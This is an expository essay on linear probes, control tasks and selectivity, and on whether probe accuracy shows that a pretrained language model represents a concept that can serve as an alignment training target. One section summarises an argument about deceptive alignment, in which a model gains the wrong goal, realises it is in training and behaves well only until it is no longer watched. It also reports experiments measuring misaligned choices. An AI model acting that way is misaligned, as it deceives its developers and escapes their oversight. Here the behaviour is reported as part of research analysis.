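# Linear probe accuracy as evidence that a pretrained model already represents a target concept

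## What a linear probe measures and why it is used to judge a training target

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network, without changing the network itself. It predicts some property of the network's input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence describes a betrayal. When the predictions are accurate on new inputs, researchers often conclude that the network already represents the property. In work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, some people also expect that it will be easy to train the network towards such a property. Both conclusions rest on a single accuracy figure, which depends on the classifier as well as the network.

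Language models get their abilities in two main stages. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to requests, until it behaves as they want. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 550 billion tokens before fine-tuning and about 4 billion in the main stage of fine-tuning. A good deal therefore depends on what a model learns in pretraining.

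A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list at a given layer and position, written *h*, is the model's representation of the input there. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning in advance, so researchers need a tool to find out what information they contain. The most common one is the probe.

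### The procedure

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for image classifiers, at about the time that other researchers began to use similar classifiers on language models. The recipe has barely changed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, followed it to look for moral concepts in OLMo-2 1B, an open model that had gone through pretraining only:

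1. Choose a concept and collect labelled inputs. Reblitz-Richardson took six categories of moral concern from psychology (care and harm, loyalty and betrayal, and so on) and used forty pairs of sentences for each. One sentence in a pair has the moral content. The other is neutral and matches it in length, structure and topic.
2. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the fitting of the probe can alter its weights.
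3. Run every input through the model and record *h* at some layer. OLMo-2 1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per token. Reblitz-Richardson averaged over the tokens, which leaves one vector of 2,048 numbers for each sentence at each layer.
4. Fit a linear classifier on part of the data, here 32 of the 40 pairs.
5. Test it on the rest.

The classifier has the form

p(label | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

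*W* has a row of weights for each label, and *b* has a constant for each. Together they give each label a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Fitting the probe means choosing *W* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct label. With only two labels, the formula reduces to one weight vector *w* and one constant *b*, and the probe predicts "yes" when *w·h* + *b* is above zero. The boundary between the two predictions is flat and perpendicular to *w* in the space of activations.

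Some researchers shrink *h* first. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, compress each vector to 16 numbers and then fit the same softmax formula. Such choices affect the result. Belinkov (2021) notes in a critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, that accuracy depends on the model, the form of the probe, and the data used to train each. It is therefore safest to call a concept *decodable* only relative to a stated family of probes and a stated amount of training data, as in "decodable by a linear probe from 64 sentences."

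### Three things "represents" can mean

Saying that a model represents a concept can mean that the information is present in the activations, that a simple readout can extract it, or that the model uses it. People easily conflate these claims, though they differ greatly in strength.

It takes very little for a layer to contain information about a concept. No layer can add information about the input. If *y* is the property, *x* the input and *h* the layer's activations, then by the data processing inequality the mutual information between *h* and *y* is at most that between *x* and *y*. But if the text determines whether the concept applies, any layer from which the text could be reconstructed also contains that information, however useless the network. If containing the information counts as representing the concept, an early layer of a language model represents irony or tax fraud whenever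 the input text does.

Saying that information is readable is a stronger claim than saying that it is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The printout contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person decide whether to run. They see a deep network as making a similar conversion, losing information layer by layer while putting the rest into a form that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe is itself a simple readout, so its accuracy is direct evidence of readability.

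Whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the rest of its computation, which a linear probe does not measure. Researchers train the probe afterwards on recorded activations, and its score does not depend on the model's output. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They accept probing as a way to show that information is present and to suggest hypotheses, but they list "the model uses it" among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support.

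Belinkov found that earlier researchers had interpreted a high score as evidence of a representation's quality, its readability, its extractability, or sometimes how the model does its task, often without defining any of these. Researchers can also be wrong about *what* is readable. Klein (2026) found in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that probes of equal accuracy can differ several-fold in how much their scores change with an attribute that merely accompanies the concept.

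### From accuracy to a training target

Call the property that a training goal refers to the target concept. It might be harm to the user, or honesty, or whether an instruction comes from somebody entitled to give it. The inference at issue then goes like this:

- A linear probe predicts the target concept from the pretrained model's activations with high accuracy.
- So the model already holds the concept.
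- So training the model towards the concept will need little data, and the trained model will generalise as intended.

The last line is the claim that the concept is *natural* for this model. Naturalness is how readily a given pretrained model can learn to act on a concept and extend it to new cases as intended. It depends on both the concept and the model, so a concept that is easy for people may be hard for a particular network, and vice versa.

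In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2023) give an early example of using accuracy to argue that a model already represents a concept. They used pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurts the gums. They embedded the scenarios with an OpenAI model and reduced each comparison to a single number, its position along the direction in which the data varied most. Using that number alone, they identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set. They concluded that pretrained models "implicitly grasp concepts of pleasure and pain".

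This is unusually clean evidence of readability, because the labels were used only to decide which end of the scale counted as pleasant. It is less clear that the scale measures wellbeing. The figure is the best result from several models and seven prompt wordings, and a scale that only separated pleasant from unpleasant vocabulary might score about as well on pairs like the toothbrushes.

There is an intuitive reason to expect that a concept the model already represents will be easy to train. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each of which lowers the error on the current examples. If some direction in the activations already tracks the concept, connecting that direction to the output takes a much smaller change than building the concept from nothing. But fine-tuning may instead use something else in the activations that fits the training examples equally well. Whether a network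 reuses its old features depends in part on the scale of its initial weights in different layers, according to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026). In 2021 Belinkov could cite few cases in which a probing result had helped anyone tune a model better. Direct tests are recent, and at least one is encouraging. Across eleven language models, Mehri and Schütze found a strong correlation between how linearly readable a relation is before fine-tuning and how well new facts built on it generalise afterwards.

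Much of the interest in this inference comes from an argument about the order in which a model learns things. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton considers the worry that a model might acquire the wrong goal, realise that it is in training, and behave well only until its developers stop watching. Wheaton argues that this requires the model to have a lasting goal of its own before it understands what the developers want, and that pretraining makes this order unlikely. A model trained on so much text will already have concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical limits, so training only has to point the model at them and doesn't reward it for building and keeping a separate stand-in.

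This argument depends on two conditions. Fine-tuning has to include examples where the intended goal and its stand-ins lead to different behavior, and the model has to understand the intended goal before it has a goal of its own to protect. Wheaton accepts that if this understanding comes later, it helps the model pretend to have the intended goal. So a readable concept of the developers' goal would not be reassuring by itself. Still, the premise that pretrained models have the relevant concepts is empirical, and a probe seems like the obvious way to check it.

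There is also experimental evidence that pretraining affects later alignment. Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same web text but varied what it contained about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose training text included about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the other.

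That shows a lasting effect of pretraining content on behaviour. However, Tice and colleagues compared the models' choices and did not probe for the concept of an aligned action, so we cannot tell whether the effect came from a more readable concept or just from a habit of expecting AI systems to behave well. A model pretrained with extra documents about *misbehaving* AI did worse than the ordinary model before fine-tuning, at 51%, but better after it. They suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to single out that behaviour. This would fit the idea that a concept is easier to train on if the model already represents it, though here the training pushed the model away from the concept.

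### Thermometers and craftspeople

The first step of the inference is open to question because the probe trains on labelled examples of the concept it is supposed to detect. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has "just learned the task". If *h* preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A high score would then reflect the probe's learning, and any other faithful record of the text would have given the same score.

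Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, placed at many points in a network to measure it without disturbing it. On this view, a probe's accuracy depends on the representation being measured. Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A capable probe can do well even on a poor representation, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. Alain and Bengio also recognized that probes have trainable parameters of their own, and warned that a probe with too many inputs might overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless.

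The moral probes described above show that this worry applies even to a linear classifier. Each one has 2,049 parameters and trains on 64 sentences. With so many more weights than examples, a good fit to the training labels is not evidence of anything, so only the held-out sentences can test the probe. Each moral category has sixteen of those, so a single mistake lowers accuracy by about six percentage points. They also come from the same source as the training sentences, a language model that wrote the candidate pairs, so any quirk that distinguishes its moral sentences will help the probe as much in the test as in training. Reblitz-Richardson refitted the probes on resampled data to see whether their directions were stable, but leaves open whether the six directions share moral content or just emotional charge. Hewitt and Liang's own remedy is to train the same probe on random labels and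 see how well it does.

The rival explanation is less of a problem for a training target, because fine-tuning also gets examples of the desired behaviour. If a probe learns a concept from 64 sentences, the concept is quick to learn from those activations, whether the model already represented it or the probe learned it, and quick learning is part of what naturalness means. If the probe needed a hundred thousand examples, its accuracy would be much weaker evidence, because a developer could not count on fine-tuning to learn the concept from fewer. The accuracy figure alone does not distinguish these cases.

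### Why a linear form, and what a low score shows

The main reason for choosing a linear probe is to limit what the probe itself can learn. A linear classifier has less capacity than a multilayer network on the same inputs, meaning that it can fit fewer different labellings, so it is less able to construct the concept itself. A linear probe also suits the architecture. A classifier's last layer is a linear map followed by a softmax, so training pushes the final representation towards linear readability. Inside a language model, the attention and feed-forward blocks likewise begin by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so the next block could pick up a linearly readable property in a single step. Linear probes are also practical because fitting one with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so a poor score cannot result from getting stuck in a local minimum.

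Many researchers would add that models store concepts as directions in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear probes among the evidence for this hypothesis, so defending the probes by appealing to it is partly circular. They also list several nonlinear counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

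Those counterexamples are one reason a low score is weak evidence that the concept is absent. A linear probe can fail because the model encodes the concept nonlinearly, because the experimenter looked at the wrong layer, or because there were too few examples. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on grammatical structure, multilayer probes recovered links between words that simpler probes missed, even after tuning to limit how much the probes could memorise. Early work often treated a low score as strong evidence of absence. Belinkov quotes researchers who inferred from a failed classifier that the property was not in the representation, or not in any useful form.

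A linear probe can also fail because its labels don match the way the model represents the concept. Othello-GPT is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at recovering whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes succeeded, and editing the board state they recovered changed the moves the model predicted, so the model had the information and used it. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda then relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes worked. The model had represented the board linearly all along. A developer who drops a training target because a probe failed may likewise have used the wrong labels.

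## Probes trained on random labels: control tasks and selectivity

If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang turned this comparison into a standard method. Its usefulness depends heavily on how the experimenter randomizes the labels, and many recent papers use a version of the test that a probe of any size would pass.

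### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, the task of assigning each word in a sentence to one of 45 grammatical categories, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They took activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word together with its context on both sides. The labels came from the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated corpus of English, which provided 39,832 training sentences.

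A control task keeps the sentences, the activations and the 45 possible tags, but replaces the labels. Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word (word type) one tag at random, drawing tags in proportion to their real frequencies. If "dog" gets the tag for a past-tense verb, every "dog" in the training and test sentences is labeled a past-tense verb, whatever its role in the sentence. If C(*v*) is the tag for word type *v*, the correct output for a sentence *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ is C(*x*₁), …, C(*x*ₜ).

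The probe has to learn this mapping from its training labels, because ELMo's training ended before the tags were drawn. ELMo's activations may identify the word, but they cannot contain its tag. Since each word's tag is drawn independently, the probe cannot infer it from the tags of other words and has to memorise it.

The tags a probe memorises carry over to new sentences, because a word such as "dog" keeps its random tag there. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, where *s* is the share of test words whose type also occurs in the training data and *c* is the accuracy of guessing on the rest. For example, if 97% of the test words had types seen in training and one guess in ten was right, the maximum would be 97.3%. So a probe can score very highly on held-out text without having learned anything about English grammar.

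Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

### Results on ELMo

The linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so the hidden layer improved accuracy almost entirely on the random tags. The linear probe can also memorise, since 71.2% is high for a random task with 45 possible answers.

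These results show that the larger probe could have got most of the way to 97.3% on the real task by memorising, and that its accuracy alone would not reveal this. They do not prove that it memorised, because selectivity measures what a probe can do with word identities, which may differ from what it did on the real task.

Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten hidden-layer probes and compared their errors. The hidden-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotation marks it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe detects signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately, then combines them into a category. The linear probe is less able to do that. If they are right, the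 hidden-layer probe constructed some of the distinctions itself, rather than the representation already encoding them.

Their other task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically, as an object depends on its verb. The control randomly assigned each word type a rule: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The closest probe to a linear one was bilinear, scoring each candidate *j* for word *i* as *h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ. It reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6 points. (The paper's text gives 16.7, which is the figure with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

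### Which limits on the probe helped

Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes less able to memorise without lowering their accuracy on the real task. Each cell below gives real-task accuracy, control-task accuracy and selectivity.

| Task and probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Limit chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
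| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Parts of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependencies, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

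For parts of speech, the probes in the last column are limited in size. The linear probe can use only ten directions in the activations (its weight matrix has rank 10), and the others have hidden layers of ten units instead of a thousand. These limits lowered accuracy on the real task by at most 0.2 points, but they lowered accuracy on the control task by 7 points for the linear probe and by about 12 for the others. Most of a typical probe's capacity was therefore unnecessary for the real task. For dependencies, the best limit was usually weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

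Cutting the training set to a tenth or a hundredth also raised selectivity for parts of speech. A probe can learn a general rule from a few sentences, but it cannot memorise the tag of a word absent from its training data. For dependencies, the smaller sets reduced accuracy on the real task too much.

Dropout, which switches off random inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to regularise a probe at the time. It made linear and bilinear probes more selective but had almost no effect on probes with hidden layers. Dropout reduces overfitting, which shows up as a gap between training and test accuracy, but memorising word types produces little gap because the same words appear in the test set. Hewitt and Liang therefore warn that closing the gap is not enough to make a probe selective.

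### Shuffling the labels item by item

It is easier to give every item its own random label than to group the items first, and many researchers do this instead. It looks like the same test, but it is a much weaker one. Suppose the experimenter trains a probe on most of the randomly labelled items and tests it on the rest. The label *y* of a test item has no connection with the item's activations or with any training label. So whatever the prediction *ŷ*,

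P(*ŷ* = *y*) = Σₖ P(*ŷ* = *k*) P(*y* = *k*) = 1/*K*

if the *K* labels are equally common. This holds for a linear probe, and it holds just as well for a network with a billion parameters that has memorised every training item. Chance accuracy on the test items is guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the probe lacks the capacity to learn labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang were aware of the difference. They randomised by word type so that their control would keep a strong structure for the probe to learn.

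The item-level version is common in work from 2026. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether a vision-language model had received a real image or a black one, and reached at least 99% accuracy in every model. As a control, they labelled the activations for 1,000 real images at random, half 0 and half 1. The same probe averaged 48% to 49% on held-out images in the three models they tried. They concluded that the original probes were not exploiting a "generic separability of arbitrary partitions". But a probe cannot predict random labels on new, unrelated images better than chance, however well it can separate the images it was trained on.

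*Cosine Misleads* (2026) attributes the same construction to Hewitt and Liang. It assigns each question in a visual benchmark one random answer letter from A to D and reports selectivity above 25 points. Control accuracy should be near 25% for any probe, so this selectivity is just accuracy above chance.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probe accuracies between 69% and 91% with the real labels, for a three-way classification in thirteen models. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 32.8% for both a model with 90 million parameters and one with 32 billion. The larger model's activation vectors are far longer, which gives a linear probe much more capacity. A measure of capacity should reflect that difference, but the shuffled-label accuracies for these two models do not.

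Another variant randomises only the training labels and tests on the true ones. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for probes of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which they believe shows that "the probes are not learning the concepts themselves". Again, no probe could have done better on average, because the random training labels were unrelated to the concepts. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, ran the same check on probes for intention, obligation and three other factors in judgements of blame, with the same result.

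The conclusions of these papers may still be right, because some rest on better evidence than the random labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues also compressed the activations before probing. In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe scored 78% with 40 parameters and 91% with the full 4,096. The small probe could have learned only a limited amount on its own, though they accept that some of the accuracy may come from what it learned. For part of their data, Yu and colleagues trained on seven types of scenario and tested on an eighth, so memorising the training scenarios would not have helped the probe. The random labels add very little to the evidence in either study.

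Item-level shuffling can expose a bug or a leak, such as copies of the same item in the training and test sets, and it gives the right baseline when some labels are more common than others. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles this way, swapping whole sequences of labels between inputs ten times. The control accuracies stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of what position in the sequence alone would predict, so they confirm that baseline but do not measure the probe's capacity. A survey by Barez and colleagues also confuses item-level shuffling with control tasks, describing a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs and leaving out the grouping by word type.

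### A control for a sentence-level concept

Alignment researchers mostly care about concepts that apply to whole sentences or conversations, which have no obvious counterpart to the word type. Belinkov considers it "less clear" how to use control tasks for these concepts. I think most experimenters would agree that the solution is to find another group that recurs in both the training and the test data.

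Suppose we have 2,000 sentences, 20 on each of 100 topics such as sourdough, tax law and handguns. We randomly label 50 topics A and 50 topics B, then give each sentence its topic's label. The resulting "concept" is arbitrary, since it covers sourdough and handguns but not tax law only because of the random draw. If we hold out 400 sentences at random for testing, each topic has on average 16 sentences in the training set and four in the test set.

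A linear probe can learn this very well. Suppose each activation *h* is the sum of a part that depends only on the topic and a part that varies from sentence to sentence. With 2,048 numbers per activation, 100 topic parts can all be at right angles to one another. If they are, let *w* be the sum of the topic parts with label A minus the sum of those with label B. Ignoring the varying part, *w·h* is then positive for every A sentence and negative for every B sentence. This works for any labelling of the topics.

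Suppose each topic part has length 20 and the varying part adds independent noise with standard deviation 1 to each of the 2,048 numbers. The noise then has a length of about 45, more than twice that of the topic part. A probe that estimates each topic part by averaging its sixteen training sentences produces values of *w·h* with a mean of +400 or −400 and a standard deviation of about 235, so it classifies between 95% and 96% of the held-out sentences correctly. With item-level random labels, the same probe on the same activations would score 50%.

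Suppose a probe detects the target concept, harm to the user, with 94% accuracy, and the harmful sentences come mostly from certain topics. If the topic control scores 95%, the probe may only be looking up the topic. A model fine-tuned on such data could also learn to rely on topic, and might then treat a question about handguns in a museum as harmful. If the control scores only 60%, topic lookup is a poor explanation of the 94%. It is also a poor explanation, whatever the control score, if every topic has as many harmful sentences as harmless ones. The matched pairs in Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes provide this kind of balance.

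The experimenter can also hold out whole topics. The control probe's accuracy then falls to 50%, because the new topics' labels are random, while a probe that detects harm should still work. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the split between training and test data matters. The paper tracks twelve linguistic properties across published checkpoints from the pretraining of two Pythia models. For properties such as part of speech, the two sets shared word types, so a control probe could score well by memorising. For statistics of short token sequences, such as the probability of a token pair, the two sets shared no sequences. The control probes then did worse than a constant guess at the average, so their scores were negative. Subtracting those scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's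 score, so selectivity no longer measured memorisation.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use a group-level control outside grammar. They let a model reason step by step, then copied the activations from one point in that reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They called a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and used a linear probe to predict which states were recovering. Early states recover more often than late ones, so a probe might succeed just by detecting position. To control for this, they gave each position in the reasoning one fixed random label and tested on new questions.

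They report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 25 tasks was 0.84 for the real labels and 0.62 for the arbitrary ones. The arbitrary-label score is well above chance, as expected if the control measures something. They also shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relation between states and labels. That control reached 0.55, so position explains only a small part of the real result. They also used the method to find a failure in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the real-label probe scored 0.52 on a task about causal judgements, slightly below the arbitrary-label control.

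A control of this kind tests only for the shortcut the experimenter thought of. A probe that cannot use position might still use topic, length or the source of the text, so each suspected shortcut needs its own control.

### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang's argument assumes that a probe's success on a control task comes from the probe itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where that assumption leads to the wrong conclusion. They trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed before the input, to make a frozen GPT-2 output the part of speech. They compared this method with ordinary probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's activations, and repeated all the experiments on a GPT-2 with random weights.

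| Method | Real task, pretrained | Control, pretrained | Selectivity, pretrained | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

Of the linear probe, the multilayer probe and the prefix, the prefix has the lowest selectivity, but it also seems to have the least ability to learn by itself. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, the prefix learned almost nothing on either the real task or the control. Its control score fell by 67 points, compared with 24 for the multilayer probe and 13 for the linear probe. They conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

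The objection is correct, but how much it matters varies. In Wang and colleagues' Pythia models, control scores changed much less than the real scores during pretraining. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply slightly higher control accuracy on an untrained network than on ELMo's first layer. The important factor seems to be how easily the probe can recover the word's identity, which pretraining can make easier or harder.

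Hewitt and Liang can also reply that they never needed the representation to be irrelevant. It doesn't contain the random tags, but it does contain the word identities that the probe has to look up, and these are more accessible in some representations than in others. They used this fact to argue that comparing ELMo's two layers by accuracy alone is misleading. On this reading, control accuracy measures how well a given probe can memorise from a given representation. It is still the right quantity for judging the probe's score on that representation, but it can't be assumed to stay the same when the probe is used on another network.

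The prefix is a harder case because it changes the model's internal computation. Some of the lookup then happens in GPT-2's own layers, which Li and colleagues suggest is why the prefix needs a pretrained network. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for the probe alone to have learned the task.

In their experiment, training a prefix, which is a light form of fine-tuning, taught GPT-2 an arbitrary tag for each word with 74% accuracy after one pass over the data. When a concept is used as a training target, a pretrained model can evidently learn it quickly without having represented it beforehand. Naturalness involves both quick learning and intended generalisation, but these tags have no intended generalisation to words outside the training set.

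### How much selectivity is enough

There is no agreed value above which a probe counts as selective, and there probably can't be one, because the range of possible values depends on the task. With two equally common labels, selectivity can hardly exceed 50 points because guessing gets half of the control task right, but it can be much higher with 45 labels. Selectivity also depends on how many groups recur in the test set and how easily the probe can identify them.

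Selectivity can be low even when the model has learned the concept. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every checkpoint for two grammatical properties: the distance from a word to the one it depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence's structure. The random labels were easier to predict than the true ones because the word is very easy to identify from the activations, while both properties depend more on context than on the word. But selectivity for both rose steadily during pretraining, which would not be visible from checking only whether it was above zero.

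Selectivity is usually defended as a way to compare probes on the same task and activations. This works well when the probes are equally accurate, as with parts of speech in ELMo, where there is no reason to prefer the hidden-layer probe. It works less well for dependencies, where the hidden-layer probes were more accurate but less selective. Hewitt and Liang accept that one might choose the more accurate probe there, but they don't say how much selectivity to give up for a given gain in accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures both tasks in bits instead of subtracting control-task accuracy from real-task accuracy.

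*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a more basic objection, that a word-type control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag. The best possible solution to the control is therefore a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. So the control tests only lookup, and a probe that is poor at lookup might still be good at combining features into a concept. The paper proposes comparing the representation with a transformed version of itself instead. Belinkov reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments, which suggests that the choice between them matters less than the choice of groups.

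An experimenter who wants a firmer standard than a single difference can repeat the control with many random labellings of the topics, such as a hundred, each on the same split. If the real score is clearly above the distribution of control scores, the concept is easier for the probe to learn than an arbitrary division of the same topics, though this does not show that the concept is the one the experimenter had in mind.

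## What a linear probe can learn by itself, and measures that charge for it

The linear probe that reached 71.2% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags did so because it had enough weights to memorize a large share of them. With enough dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any labelling of a set of points, and the activations of current language models have thousands of dimensions. Restricting a probe to a linear form therefore limits it much less than one might expect. Several researchers have proposed measures that penalize a probe for whatever it had to learn.

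### Counting the labellings

There are 2^*N* ways to label *N* activation vectors, each with *d* numbers, as plus or minus. If we leave out the constant *b* for now, a probe can separate a labelling when some weight vector *w* makes *w·h* positive for every vector *h* labelled plus and negative for every one labelled minus. If the vectors are linearly independent, which requires *N* to be at most *d*, such a *w* exists for every labelling. This is because, if *H* is the matrix with the vectors as rows and *y* is the column of labels written as +1s and −1s, the equations *Hw* = *y* are independent and so have a solution for every *y*.

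The information theorist Thomas Cover counted the separable labellings for any number of vectors. People usually date the theorem to 1965, but Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already proved it in a report for the US Air Force, with credit to several earlier authors. The number is

S(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *d*−1)],

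where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The vectors have to be in general position, which means that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof, which adds one vector to a separable labelling of *N* vectors. If some separating boundary passes through the new vector, a slight tilt puts the vector on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend in two ways is S(*N*, *d*−1). Hence S(*N*+1, *d*) = S(*N*, *d*) + S(*N*, *d*−1), and applying this repeatedly, down to a single vector with two labellings, gives the formula. Three vectors in a plane have 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 separable labellings out of 8, and four have 2 × (1 + 3) =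 8 out of 16.

Dividing by 2^*N* gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, which equals the probability of getting fewer than *d* heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is 1 when *N* is at most *d* and exactly one half when *N* = 2*d*. In high dimensions, it drops sharply as *N* passes 2*d*.

A model such as Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers per activation. Given 2,000 examples in general position, a linear probe can fit all 2^2000 possible labellings. It can still fit practically all labellings of 7,800 examples, but only half of those of 8,192 and about five in a million of those of 8,600. The constant *b* adds one dimension, which hardly changes these figures. So a perfect fit to 2,000 training labels is no evidence that the model represents the concept.

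Real activations are not always in general position. ELMo's embedding layer gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, so no probe on that layer can assign the word two different tags. Activations may also lie close to a much lower-dimensional space. Separating arbitrary labels then takes very large weights, which regularisation discourages. Cover's count is therefore an upper limit, and a well-regularised probe may fit far fewer labellings.

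*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses a related limit to argue for probing. It shows that if the labels are coin flips and the probe's parameters can store *P* bits, training accuracy can exceed chance only by an amount that shrinks like √(*P*/*N*) as the number of examples *N* grows. High training accuracy on a large enough dataset would then mean that the model already holds information about the labels. But 4,096 weights of 16 bits each give *P* = 65,536, and with 2,000 examples the square root is about 5.7, so the bound allows any accuracy up to 100%. Even on larger datasets, high accuracy only rules out coin-flip labels. A label such as "harmful" depends on the text, so a probe on any faithful record of the text could rule them out too.

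### What a held-out test repairs

Suppose a probe has separated 2,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. Adding a new activation makes 2,001 vectors, which is still fewer than the number of dimensions, so one boundary that fits the training set classifies the new vector as positive, while another that fits just as well classifies it as negative. Cover called such a vector ambiguous. The share of ambiguous vectors falls slowly as the examples outnumber the dimensions. For a random separable labelling in high dimensions, about a third of new vectors are still ambiguous with four times as many examples as dimensions.

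Yet probes often do well on new examples even when they are trained on far fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. This may be because vectors of the same category bunch together and training puts the boundary midway between the bunches, neither of which Cover's analysis considers. Good held-out accuracy is therefore evidence that the activations are organised in a way that lets ordinary fitting extend the labels from some examples to others.

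A held-out test does not show how much the probe had to learn, though, and it does not detect when the probe has memorised groups, such as word types, that recur in the test data.

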